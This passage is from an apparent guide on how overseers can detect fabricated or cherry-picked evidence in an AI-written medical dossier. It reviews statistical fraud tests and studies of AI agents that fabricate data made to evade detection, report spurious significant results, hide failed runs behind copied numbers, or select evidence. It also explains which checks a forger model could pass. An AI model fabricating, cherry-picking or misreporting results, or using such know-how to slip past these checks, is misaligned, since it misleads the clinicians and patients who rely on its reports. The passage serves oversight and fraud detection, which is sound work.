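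Ten supportive documents would be weaker evidence than five, with a likelihood ratio of only about 2, because honest sources would rarely agree so completely, while an AI could forge ten documents almost as easily as five. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. Each witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not, so an identification is about four times as likely when the suspect is guilty. But the model also assumes that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, the probability after unanimous identifications peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and then declines as more are added. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker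 evidence than three.

The limit of 1/f depends on several assumptions. "The whole set" means any set at least as convincing as this one, not only one with this exact wording. The limit applies only to documents the forger could have produced. If the committee finds separate evidence beyond the forger's reach, such as a regulator's own analysis, that evidence multiplies the odds again. f is a judgment, not a measured rate, so one committee member might put it at 5% and another at 1%, which changes the limit from 20 to 100. f should be higher for a drug that could earn its maker billions than for an old generic that nobody profits from.

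A check lowers f if a forged set would probably fail it. Suppose the committee calls the trial hospital, and only one forged set in ten would pass this check. If the hospital confirms the trial, f falls from 5% to 0.5% and the limit rises from 20 to 200. Early archive captures, registry entries made before anyone had a motive to forge them, and signatures from a known regulator can also lower f. Existence checks and support checks barely change f, because a competent forger passes them easily. Collecting more documents of the same kind or having a second model read the same files doesn't help either.

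The committee can multiply the effects of two checks only if no single trick would defeat both. A forger who controls the institute's website can post a false phone number as well as a false report, so calling that number adds almost nothing to reading the page. It is much better to call the hospital on a number from a public directory and look up the trial in a regulator's files, because the forger would have to corrupt two separate institutions to defeat both checks.

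## Examining a source and its data for signs of fabrication

A trial can come from a real hospital and still report results for patients who never existed. An overseer has to examine the numbers to detect this. Some tests require only the published report, while others require each patient's data.

Suppose one of the trials in the migraine dossier is small, with 15 patients on the new drug and 15 on placebo.

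### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. It works on whole-number data, such as the number of migraine attacks a patient has in a month. Suppose the report gives the 30 patients an average of 3.29 attacks in the month before treatment. Their total must be a whole number, but 98 attacks would give an average of 3.27 and 99 would give 3.30, so an average of 3.29 is impossible for 30 patients.

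With 30 patients, an average of whole numbers can end in only 30 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a made-up average would fail the GRIM test about 70% of the time. With 90 patients it would fail only 10% of the time, and with 100 or more the test is useless for averages with two decimals. GRIM also doesn't apply to measurements that aren't whole numbers, such as body temperature.

Honest reports can fail too. If two of the 30 patients never filled in the questionnaire and the other 28 had 92 attacks, the reported average of 3.29 is correct, and only the sample size in the table is wrong. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of forensic methods in psychology, describes a sample of articles in which about half had at least one impossible average. One failure is therefore a reason to ask the authors for an explanation, not to accuse them of fraud.

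Many failures at once are more serious than a single one. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM and GRIMMER, a similar test for standard deviations, to four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. Crone and Green report at least 150 inconsistencies in the four papers. They also describe SPRITE, a tool that builds a set of individual values that matches a published average and spread. One of the lab's studies measured how many carrots children aged 3 to 5 ate, and the values SPRITE produced implied that some children had eaten at least 46. Journals eventually retracted 15 of the lab's studies.

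### P-values that do not match

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. They calculate p from a test statistic, such as t, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Many reports give all three numbers, so a reader can redo the calculation.

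Comparing two groups of 15 patients gives 28 degrees of freedom. Suppose the migraine trial reports t(28) = 1.80, p = .03. The correct p-value is about .08, so the drug's benefit is not significant.

Statcheck is a free program that does this automatically. It finds the results in an article, recalculates each p-value and flags any that don't match. If the error moves a result across the .05 line, the program labels it a gross inconsistency. It also allows for rounding. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, which looks like an error. But t could have been anything between 1.95 and 2.05 before rounding, and the p-values for that range run from .0498 to .0613, so statcheck accepts the result.

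They ran the program on about 258,000 results from eight psychology journals. Half of the papers with such results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. These errors are much too common to be good evidence of fraud.

Nuijten and Polanin (2020) put statcheck's sensitivity between 85% and 100%, depending on the program's settings, and its false alarm rate at 4% or less. Those figures cover only the results it can read. In a comparison with a manual search, it read 67.5% of the results and missed most of those in tables. If errors are equally common in the results it can't read, it would catch roughly 58% to 68% of all errors. It also wrongly flags p-values that authors have adjusted for multiple tests. The biggest obstacle for the hospital committee is that statcheck needs a reporting style few journals outside psychology use, so somebody would have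 to recalculate the migraine trial's p-values by hand.

### Groups that are too similar or too different

In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the two groups' baseline characteristics, such as age and weight, should differ about as much as chance would produce. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, tests for this by calculating a p-value for each characteristic and combining these into a single p-value for the trial.

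Take a larger migraine trial, with 100 patients in each group and ages that have a standard deviation of 12 years. The standard error of the difference between the groups' average ages is

12 × √(2/100) ≈ 1.7 years.

A difference of one or two years between the groups' averages is normal. A difference of 8 years would occur by chance in about three trials in a million, so something probably went wrong with the randomisation or the data. Averages within 0.1 years of each other are not suspicious on their own, since about 4.7% of honest trials would have them. But the probability of five unrelated characteristics all matching that closely is 0.047⁵, or about one in 4 million. People who invent data often make the groups too similar because they underestimate how much chance varies.

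The test doesn't apply if the researchers didn't randomise, or if they deliberately balanced the groups on the characteristics being tested. Multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the evidence when characteristics are related, as height and weight are.

A tiny p-value doesn't show who is at fault. The New England Journal of Medicine adopted a version of this test and investigated trials with a combined p-value below 0.01. One of them, the well-known PREDIMED trial of the Mediterranean diet, had a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but Carlisle lists it as the only earlier discovery in which the cause wasn't deceit.

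The test also misses most false data. Carlisle applied it to 526 trials and, by various means, found false data in 73 of them. The combined p-value was below 0.01 in only 12 of those 73 trials, a sensitivity of 16%, and in 13 of the other 453, a false alarm rate of 3%. The true sensitivity may be even lower, because a low p-value often led Carlisle to look more closely at a trial.

### Patterns in digits, rows and wording

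A typical trial report gives about ten baseline averages. The spreadsheets that Carlisle obtained had a median of 4,559 cells, which gives a forger many more chances to make a mistake.

Digits are one place to look. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers in many natural datasets that begin with the digit a is

log₁₀(1 + 1/a),

which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Crone and Green explain why the law is of little use in psychology, and the same reasons apply to most clinical trials. It needs at least 250 values, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000, and it does not hold for normally distributed data such as height.

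Final digits are more useful. In 200 blood pressure readings, each final digit should appear about 20 times. If 7 appeared 40 times, that would be almost five standard deviations above the expected count. But the same excess of 0s may just mean that the nurses rounded their readings.

Copying is often easier to prove. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data for 55 publications, came under suspicion partly because his datasets had many duplicated rows. Two patients with the same age, height and weight may be a coincidence, since a trial with 100 patients contains 4,950 pairs, but a block of ten rows that appears twice in the same order is not. Even obvious copying can escape notice. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, Carlisle saw the copied segments only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some patients,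 with details such as age or weight changed, which Carlisle noticed only when he compared the three spreadsheets side by side.

Relationships between variables are harder to fake convincingly than the values in a single column. For example, heavier patients tend to be taller, and patients with more attacks usually take more painkillers. Crone and Green describe an experiment in which the correlations in people's fabricated data varied far more than those in genuine data. To check a dossier's correlations this way, the overseer needs genuine data from similar studies, which may not exist for a new drug.

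The wording of a report can also reveal fraud. Some fraudsters disguised copied text with software that swapped in synonyms, turning "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". Other reports contain details left over from a copied document, such as a reference to surgery in a trial of tablets. Such phrases are strong evidence that nobody wrote the text with care, but they don't help detect copied text that a language model has fluently reworded. An honest researcher writing in a second language may also use odd phrases.

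### INSPECT-SR

Each of these tests covers a small part of a report, so a reviewer needs a way to combine them. In *INSPECT-SR*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for randomised trials that doesn't require individual-level data. They narrowed 76 possible checks to 21 by trying them on existing reviews, running two survey rounds with more than 130 people in each, and holding meetings.

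| Domain | Checks | Examples of what the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | A retraction of this trial, or of others by the same team |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late registration, or implausible recruitment |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text, or manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Impossible averages, patient numbers that don't add up, or an implausibly large effect |

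The reviewer answers each question and then rates the domain as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", using judgement rather than a formula. A retraction would usually be enough for "serious concerns", but one arithmetical slip usually would not. The rating for the whole trial should be at least as severe as the worst domain rating, so a reviewer who finds serious concerns in one domain can stop there. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people rate each trial separately and then agree on a verdict. They advise reviewers to exclude trials with serious concerns, and to run the analysis both with and without trials that raise some concerns.

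In user testing with 40 people, an assessment took a median of 45 minutes, and half of the times fell between 27 and 74 minutes. If the migraine dossier's decisive claim relies on three trials, having two reviewers assess each one would take about four and a half hours of work in total. That is much less than the 20 hours the committee would need to check all 120 citations for support, and it looks for signs of fabrication that support checks miss.

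Wilkinson and colleagues warn that INSPECT-SR is not a test for fraud, because an honest but fatal error can look the same. They also advise against measuring its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with retractions, since journals leave many bad papers unretracted. As a result, nobody knows its sensitivity. Of the 40 testers, 37 thought their own verdicts were reasonable, but that doesn't show the verdicts were right.

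### How a few bad trials can carry a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. A few false trials can determine that estimate, even though people often treat meta-analyses as the strongest kind of medical evidence.

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, describe suspected fabrication in trials of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors gave to patients with COVID-19. Several systematic reviews had concluded that the drug reduced deaths. Investigators then found that some of the trials in those reviews appeared to be partly or wholly fabricated. The spreadsheet for one trial contained repeating blocks of data. Without the suspect trials, the evidence no longer supported a clear benefit, and later high-quality trials found a modest benefit or none.

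Suppose the genuine trials of a drug have 1,000 patients on the drug and 1,000 on placebo, with 50 deaths in each group, so they show no benefit. Two fabricated trials add 400 patients to each group, with 10 deaths on the drug and 60 on placebo. The combined totals are 60 deaths among 1,400 patients on the drug and 110 among 1,400 on placebo. The drug now seems to prevent 45% of deaths, and the result is highly statistically significant. All of the apparent benefit comes from the fabricated trials, which supplied less than a third of the patients. Real meta-analyses weight trials in more complex ways, but fabricated trials can distort them too, because a forger can choose an effect of any size.

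Reviewers assess the quality of the trials they include, mainly with tools for detecting bias in a trial's design. These tools are designed on the assumption that the trial took place. A forger can easily describe an excellent design, and according to the protocol, many questionable studies describe sound methods.

The problem extends beyond ivermectin. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that had each included at least one trial later retracted. Removing the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in about 8%. They also describe the fetal pillow, an inflatable device used in caesarean births. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation of the device after a journal retracted a trial of it. Anyone could have found some of the trial's apparent statistical anomalies in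 its abstract.

If the migraine dossier cites a meta-analysis for a decisive claim, the committee should find out which trials contribute most to the result and examine those.

### False data in 526 submitted trials

The best evidence for the value of individual-level data comes from Carlisle, who checked every randomised trial submitted to the journal Anaesthesia between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle classed data as false if they contained problems such as duplicated rows, impossible values or figures copied from other papers. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

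| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups of trials are not comparable, so the difference between them does not show that individual-level data make a reviewer about 20 times as likely to detect false data. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when something about a trial already looked suspicious, and obtained spreadsheets for 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely asked for data when a trial came from one of seven countries that submitted many manuscripts, including China, Egypt and Japan. Trials with spreadsheets were therefore already more likely to have false data than trials without them.

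Comparing the two periods avoids much of this problem, because each period includes all the trials the journal received. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials before the change and 29% after it. If the true rate was the same in both periods, the earlier approach detected only about one in eight of the trials that the later one would have. However, the mix of submissions may also have changed.

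The 44% figure isn't a good estimate for trials in general. The rate among trials with spreadsheets ranged from 2 of 11 for Japan to 9 of 10 for Egypt, and these are small numbers. Carlisle made all the judgements alone, knew where each trial came from, and acknowledges that prior suspicion of some countries may have influenced the results. Carlisle also sometimes missed false data until a second or third look. Examining one spreadsheet took more than 24 hours.

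Trials that one journal rejected could still appear in another. Journals later published 24 of the trials with false data, including 15 zombies. Three of the 24 appeared in Anaesthesia, two of them after the authors had corrected what seemed to be honest errors. An AI agent that finds one of the other 21 has no way to learn that Carlisle judged its data false.

### Later work at the same journal

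Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, analysed 209 trials submitted to Anaesthesia between March 2019 and March 2020. They classed 62 as "concerning", 51 of them because of false data. The trials come from the same journal and almost the same months as Carlisle's, and the analysis draws on the journal's investigations at the time, so it does not independently confirm Carlisle's result. The worst trials were all single-centre and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. Registration was little help, since 93% of all the trials had been registered in advance.

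The journal later requested individual-level data for every randomised trial it sent for peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that 59 of 68 author groups supplied the data. Six groups found errors in their own papers after receiving the request, and one withdrew its paper without sending any data.

This study avoids the selection problem in Carlisle's figures, but Bramley did not check the spreadsheets for false data, so we still lack the comparison needed to settle the matter. The study does show that most authors can produce a spreadsheet when a journal asks, and that the request alone leads some to check their work. A hospital committee has less influence, because Bramley suggests that authors cooperated to get their papers accepted, and they have no such reason to help a stranger after publication. A refusal is therefore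 weak evidence of fraud. The committee may do better to ask the drug's manufacturer, which wants the hospital as a customer.

### When a model generates the data

Many of the frauds above were caught because inventing hundreds of patients by hand is tedious, so people copy rows, repeat favourite digits and type in averages without calculating them. In one of Carlisle's zombie trials, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another, all 32 reported rates had an even number of patients in the numerator. If the rates were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 4 billion.

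A language model can fabricate consistent data with little effort by writing a program that generates 500 imaginary patients, then calculating the averages and p-values with ordinary statistical software. Those numbers would pass GRIM and statcheck because they are calculated from a table of individual patient records. If the program also assigns the patients to groups at random, the trial passes Carlisle's baseline test too.

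Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, tested how well forensic methods detect medical data fabricated by AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce 24 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. They made the first 12 with ordinary requests and the other 12 with a customised version of the model instructed to evade detection, then ran the same tests on both sets.

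| Datasets | Tests that found signs of fabrication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 made with ordinary requests | 103 of 304 | 33.9% |
| 12 made to evade detection | 14 of 304 | 4.6% |

Four of the second 12 datasets passed every test as authentic. The other eight still had some flaw, such as a suspicious distribution, so the tests had some value even against a deliberate attempt to defeat them. But these results cover only synthetic datasets, so we can't tell how often genuine data would raise the same flags, and a rate of 4.6% might be no higher than normal. The experiment also dates from November 2024, and today's models are far better at statistics and programming than GPT-4o.

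### Detectors trained on fabricated tables

If the published tests no longer work, a detector could instead learn what AI-generated numbers look like. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried this with papers on language technology. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers with invented results and compared them with 1,012 recent papers by human authors on similar topics.

One method for detecting fabricated papers relies on the idea that a model can imitate a table's headings more easily than its numbers. For each table, a separate language model measures how predictable the headings and labels are with the numbers hidden, and then how predictable the digits are on their own. Predictable headings appeared with unpredictable digits more often in fabricated papers than in genuine ones. The detector combines this gap with simpler signs. For example, invented columns were often too neatly ordered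 and repeated values too often.

Huang and colleagues set the detector to flag about 5% of the human-written papers. They tested it on new papers from GPT-4o and from GPT-5.2, a newer model whose papers were not in the detector's training data.

| | Papers by GPT-4o | Papers by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a fabricated paper above a real one | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 22% |
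| False alarm rate | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The ranking score fell moderately, but sensitivity fell sharply. If 5% of the papers in a collection were fabricated, about 48% of the detector's flags would be correct when GPT-4o wrote the fabrications, but only about 18% when GPT-5.2 did. An overseer rarely knows which model a forger used, so the lower figure is the better guide, and a newer model might lower it further.

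The test also can't separate invented numbers from AI writing. All the real papers had human authors and all the fabricated ones came from a model, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise tables that an AI laid out. Many honest researchers now use AI to lay out their tables. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for deciding which papers a person should read first. A small trial suggests that people need this help. When three doctoral students judged 50 tables, they ranked a fabricated table as more suspicious than a real one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

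### Rerunning the code

In computing research, an overseer can sometimes repeat the work instead of looking for statistical traces. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, built a system that takes a paper and its code and checks each reported number in four steps:

1. An AI agent lists every numerical result in the paper, along with what each figure shows.
2. It reads the code and any saved records for contradictions.
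3. If that doesn't settle the matter, it runs the experiment.
4. It classes the result as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

FabScore checked 6,978 results from 144 papers written mostly or entirely by AI systems. It verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Most of the fabricated results came from code that did not carry out the experiment described in the paper. For example, one paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its code did not measure success and instead added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

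Six researchers reviewed 144 of the results that FabScore had classed as fabricated in a sample of 30 papers, and agreed with FabScore on 142, a precision of 98.6%. FabScore's sensitivity is unknown because nobody searched the papers for fabrications it had missed. "Fabrication" here covers programming mistakes and wrong formulas as well as fraud.

At a 2025 conference for papers with AI authors, AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the results that FabScore later classed as fabricated. Most of the reviews that raised these concerns had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and very few had compared the paper with its code.

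The rates ranged from 53.6% of results for MLR-Agent to 0.4% for FARS, the newest of the AI research systems that wrote the papers. FARS's low rate may mean that better systems take fewer shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they would behave as well if told to deceive.

For the migraine trial, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the analysis on the patients' data. This would reveal a reported average that doesn't match the spreadsheet, or patients whom the researchers left out without saying so. It wouldn't reveal that the patients were imaginary, because it checks only the steps from the data to the conclusion. A forger who supplies both the data and the code can make sure they produce the published result.

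### What the forger does not control

Before submitting a report or spreadsheet, a forger can run any test that needs nothing else. GRIM, statcheck, digit counts and searches for duplicated rows are good at catching laziness, haste and honest mistakes. They are worth running because most take minutes and much of the literature dates from before capable AI models. But a trial forged with a good model and some care would probably pass them all, so a pass is only weak evidence against forgery.

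Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether forgers could use INSPECT-SR to make better fakes. They expect the checklist to detect and deter many more false trials than it helps to create, but they regard its resistance to fakes made with language models as an open question. About six of its 21 checks rely on records that third parties keep, such as retraction notices, ethics approvals and trial registries. Those six are likely to remain the most reliable, because a forger who can quickly write a flawless results table still can't backdate a trial's registration.

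Raw records are harder to forge than finished results, at least when somebody else keeps a copy. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) makes this case for materials science. In one survey, 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right only 40% to 51% of the time. Reeves-McLaren proposes that researchers publish the original files from their instruments. At a large X-ray facility, such a file records the beam's energy, the state of the detector and the time of each measurement. These details must be consistent with each other and with how the equipment was set up that day, which outsiders rarely know. Reeves-McLaren argues for this proposal but does not test it experimentally. A model trained on enough genuine files might produce a consistent fake, although the facility's own logs would still expose it.

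For the migraine trial, the equivalent records are the hospital's patient files, the pharmacy's list of drugs dispensed and the laboratory's original results. A checker would pick rows from the trial's spreadsheet at random and check that each patient attended on the dates given and received the treatment. Privacy rules would usually prevent a hospital committee from doing this itself, so it would have to ask a regulator or an independent auditor with access to the records. Checking a few rows against these records gives better evidence that the patients existed than any number of statistical tests on the whole spreadsheet, unless the hospital staff who keep the records took part in the fraud.

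## Finding the evidence that was left out

A dossier can mislead even if every source in it is genuine, because the author model also decides which sources the overseer sees. Suppose 40 studies have compared the new migraine drug with the hospital's present one, and the new drug prevented more attacks in 20 of them. The dossier cites 12 of those 20 and none of the other studies. The committee could spend weeks checking the 12 and find nothing wrong, because they all exist, support the sentences that cite them, come from separate hospitals and have patient data with no sign of fabrication.

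Every check so far starts from a citation in the dossier, so none can find a study the dossier left out. The omission also means that the 12 citations provide almost no evidence. In an earlier example, five independent supportive studies multiplied the odds by 1,024, but that assumes nobody picked them for their results. An author who can choose from 40 studies needs only five of them to be supportive. Even if the claim is false and each study has only a 20% chance of supporting it, at least five will do so about 92% of the time. If the claim is true, at least five almost certainly will. The five citations therefore multiply the odds by only about 1.08.

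### Choosing among analyses

Selection can also happen within a single study. If a drug has no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Researchers running a migraine trial could easily do 20 tests by looking at the number, length and severity of attacks, and at days off work, in each of five groups of patients. Tests on the same patients are usually correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive below 64%, but a reader who sees only the best result will still think the chance was 5%.

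Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report such false positives. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6 Luna 98%. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 60% of the time. Luna's rate was well above that, probably because the agents could also choose subgroups and statistical models.

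Reviewers who see only the final analysis usually pass it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, but an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. In a sample of 40, a majority of human experts passed 78%.

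Assigned beliefs may no longer affect newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. However, when they asked Luna for a compelling result, it reported a significant one 98% of the time. The committee should ask to see the author model's instructions, because a request for a striking result may do more damage than an assigned belief.

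Pressure can also affect only the written conclusion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an instruction to look for results that fit the hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates but changed Claude Code's verdicts. In one run, the agent stretched the usual threshold to count a result with p = .10. A reader can catch this by comparing the verdict with the numbers.

### An independent search

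To find missing studies, somebody other than the author model has to look for them:

1. Before reading the dossier, the committee writes down the question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for including a study, such as "randomised trials in adults at the licensed dose".
2. Somebody who hasn't seen the dossier, such as the hospital's librarian, runs the search and applies the rules.
3. A second person records whether each study supports the claim, without knowing which ones the dossier cites.
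4. The committee calculates the dossier's coverage of each side, which is the share of the relevant studies that it cites.

In the opening example, coverage is 60% (12 of 20 studies) on the supportive side and 0% on the other. A large difference between the sides needs an explanation, though low coverage alone is not a fault, since few dossiers can cite everything. A random draw of 12 of the 40 studies would contain only supportive ones about once in 44,000 draws.

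Suppose a search finds eight trials, which is more than most searches find. Three found a benefit and five didn't, and the dossier cites only the three that did. Its coverage is 100% of the favourable trials and 0% of the others, a result that choosing three trials at random would give one time in 56. Now suppose two of the omitted trials used half the licensed dose, so the committee's own rules exclude them. That leaves three trials on each side, and the chance rises to one in 20. The committee has to write its rules before it sees the trials, because afterwards it could find a reason to exclude almost any of them.

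A chance of one in 20 is weak evidence that the author model hid anything. Either way, the committee can read the three missing trials and decide whether the claim still holds. It should also check their size, because a trial of 50 patients counts as much toward coverage as a trial of 2,000.

The independent search can miss studies too. If the dossier cites a relevant trial that the search didn't find, the search terms were too narrow. The searcher should also use a different search tool from the one the author model used, because a tool's ranking can bias which studies the searcher reads first. Another AI model that looks for contrary evidence can help, though its reliability is a separate question.

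In their experiment with reordered search results, Xiao and colleagues also measured how much the documents an agent reads can differ from the available evidence. They compared the average score of the whole pool of documents with that of the first two the agent read. The averages fell into different categories (for, neutral or against) in 49% of runs. A statistical correction reduced this to 31%. It predicts a score for each document in the pool, then adjusts the predictions using the documents the agent read, giving more weight to those it had been unlikely to open. The predictions alone reduced the figure to 33%, so most of the improvement came from taking the unread documents into account at all.

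No correction can recover documents that the agent could never open. On a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for), let ρ be the share of such documents and m the average score of the others. The average for the whole pool then lies between

(1 − ρ)m − ρ and (1 − ρ)m + ρ.

If a quarter of the relevant studies are behind paywalls and the rest average 0.2, the true average could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.40, so the committee would not know which side the evidence favours.

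### What systematic reviews add

A systematic review is a more thorough version of the same search. The reviewers register a protocol, a dated public plan that sets out the question, the inclusion rules, the search and the outcomes they will compare. Anyone can later check whether they changed the plan after seeing the results. Cochrane's *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (2026) opens with the heading "Do not start here!", because a combined result can be very misleading if the reviewers have not first dealt with the question, the inclusion rules and the selection of studies.

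If there is a good, recent systematic review of the migraine drug, the committee can compare the review's list of trials with the dossier's citations and skip most of the searching. It still has to look for trials published since the review's search date. The committee should also search for the review independently of the dossier, since an author model can pick favorable reviews as easily as favorable trials.

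Journal searches also miss unpublished trials. Cochrane points out that many journals now require researchers to register a trial in advance, which could greatly reduce this problem. The committee can search a public registry for trials of the drug that finished some years ago but never led to a paper. It can also compare the outcomes researchers registered with those they reported. If they registered the number of attacks but published only the patients' satisfaction, the missing result was probably disappointing.

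Adding unpublished results to a meta-analysis can change its conclusion. Cochrane's training slides use the example of the antidepressant reboxetine, which looked better than placebo in published trials but showed no significant benefit in the full set.

### Inferring missing studies from published ones

Reviewers can use a funnel plot to look for signs of missing studies in the results of the studies they have. Each study is a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, which is inverted so that the most precise studies are at the top. Small studies vary more by chance, so the points should spread out towards the bottom in a symmetrical funnel. If researchers published small trials only when a drug seemed to work, one of the bottom corners will be nearly empty.

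Egger's test turns this into a calculation. It fits a straight line to the studies:

effect / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error).

If all the studies estimate the same effect and none are missing, *a* should be close to zero and *b* close to the true effect. Suppose a large migraine trial finds that the drug prevents 1 extra attack a month, with a standard error of 0.25, and a small one finds that it prevents 2.5, with a standard error of 1. The left side of the equation is 4 for the large trial and 2.5 for the small one, and 1 / standard error is 4 and 1. The line through these points has *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2. If we take the line at face value, the small trial exaggerates the benefit and the true effect is only half an attack a month.

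A line always fits two trials perfectly, so the result could easily be chance. The usual advice is to use the test only with at least ten studies, and few decisive claims have that many behind them. With fewer, the test will often miss real gaps, so a symmetrical plot of five trials doesn't show that the evidence is complete.

Besides missing results, funnel plot asymmetry can come from chance, artefacts, or real differences between small and large studies, according to Cochrane's lecture slides. For example, small trials may use weaker methods that exaggerate the benefit. The committee should also plot the trials from its own search, because the model that wrote the dossier could select citations that look symmetrical when plotted.

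### Reading the record of the work

An independent search can show that a study is missing, but not whether the model that wrote the dossier ever saw it. To find that out, the committee needs the record of the model's work, including search logs, discarded drafts and failed runs. If the log shows that the model opened five unfavourable trials and cited none of them, the committee has reason to doubt its other choices too. If the model's searches never returned those trials, a better search may be enough to repair the dossier.

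The best measurement of what such records add is in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which studied two AI systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The study looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and running several experiments but reporting only the best. For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. A language model judged each project twice, once from the finished paper alone and once with the logs and code as well.

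| Fault and material | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four faults, paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| All four faults, paper with logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |
| Reporting only the best, paper alone | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| Reporting only the best, paper with logs and code | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit projects for misconduct. With the paper alone, it did no better than chance. With the logs and code, it caught twice as many cases of selective reporting at almost the same false alarm rate. But if one project in five had this fault, only about 38% of its flags would be right, so a person would have to check them. The researchers supplied the logs and code together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. They also planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs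 to match, so their figures apply only to misconduct that leaves a trace. A current model might do better.

An AI system can report results selectively without intending to deceive. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied two systems that score their experiments to decide which to pursue or report. The scoring can include test results, which researchers should keep for the final evaluation. They gave one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, sets of five candidate experiments. When they swapped the test results so that the worst candidate in training had the best test score, the system chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the swap. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or data they had made up, without disclosing it in the paper.

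Failed runs deserve particular attention because an agent may cover them up. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes agents that correctly recognised they couldn't complete an analysis but, when told to favour results close to the original paper's, filled the gaps with numbers copied from that paper. The finished table would look complete, but a full log would still contain the failure.

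A record can also count in an author's favour. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. One of them, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped their most attractive claims when tests failed, and reported negative results instead. In five cases in the logs, a subagent misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

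This doesn't prove Africa wrong. An agent can disclose every experiment and still have chosen its data or measures after seeing early results. To find out, a reader would have to check in the log which choices came before which results.

### Who writes the log

An overseer can trust a log only if the author model didn't write it and couldn't edit it. Xiao and colleagues replaced the agent's search tool with their own, which recorded all the available documents and the one the agent selected. A log from the company that runs the model would also work if the model has no access to it.

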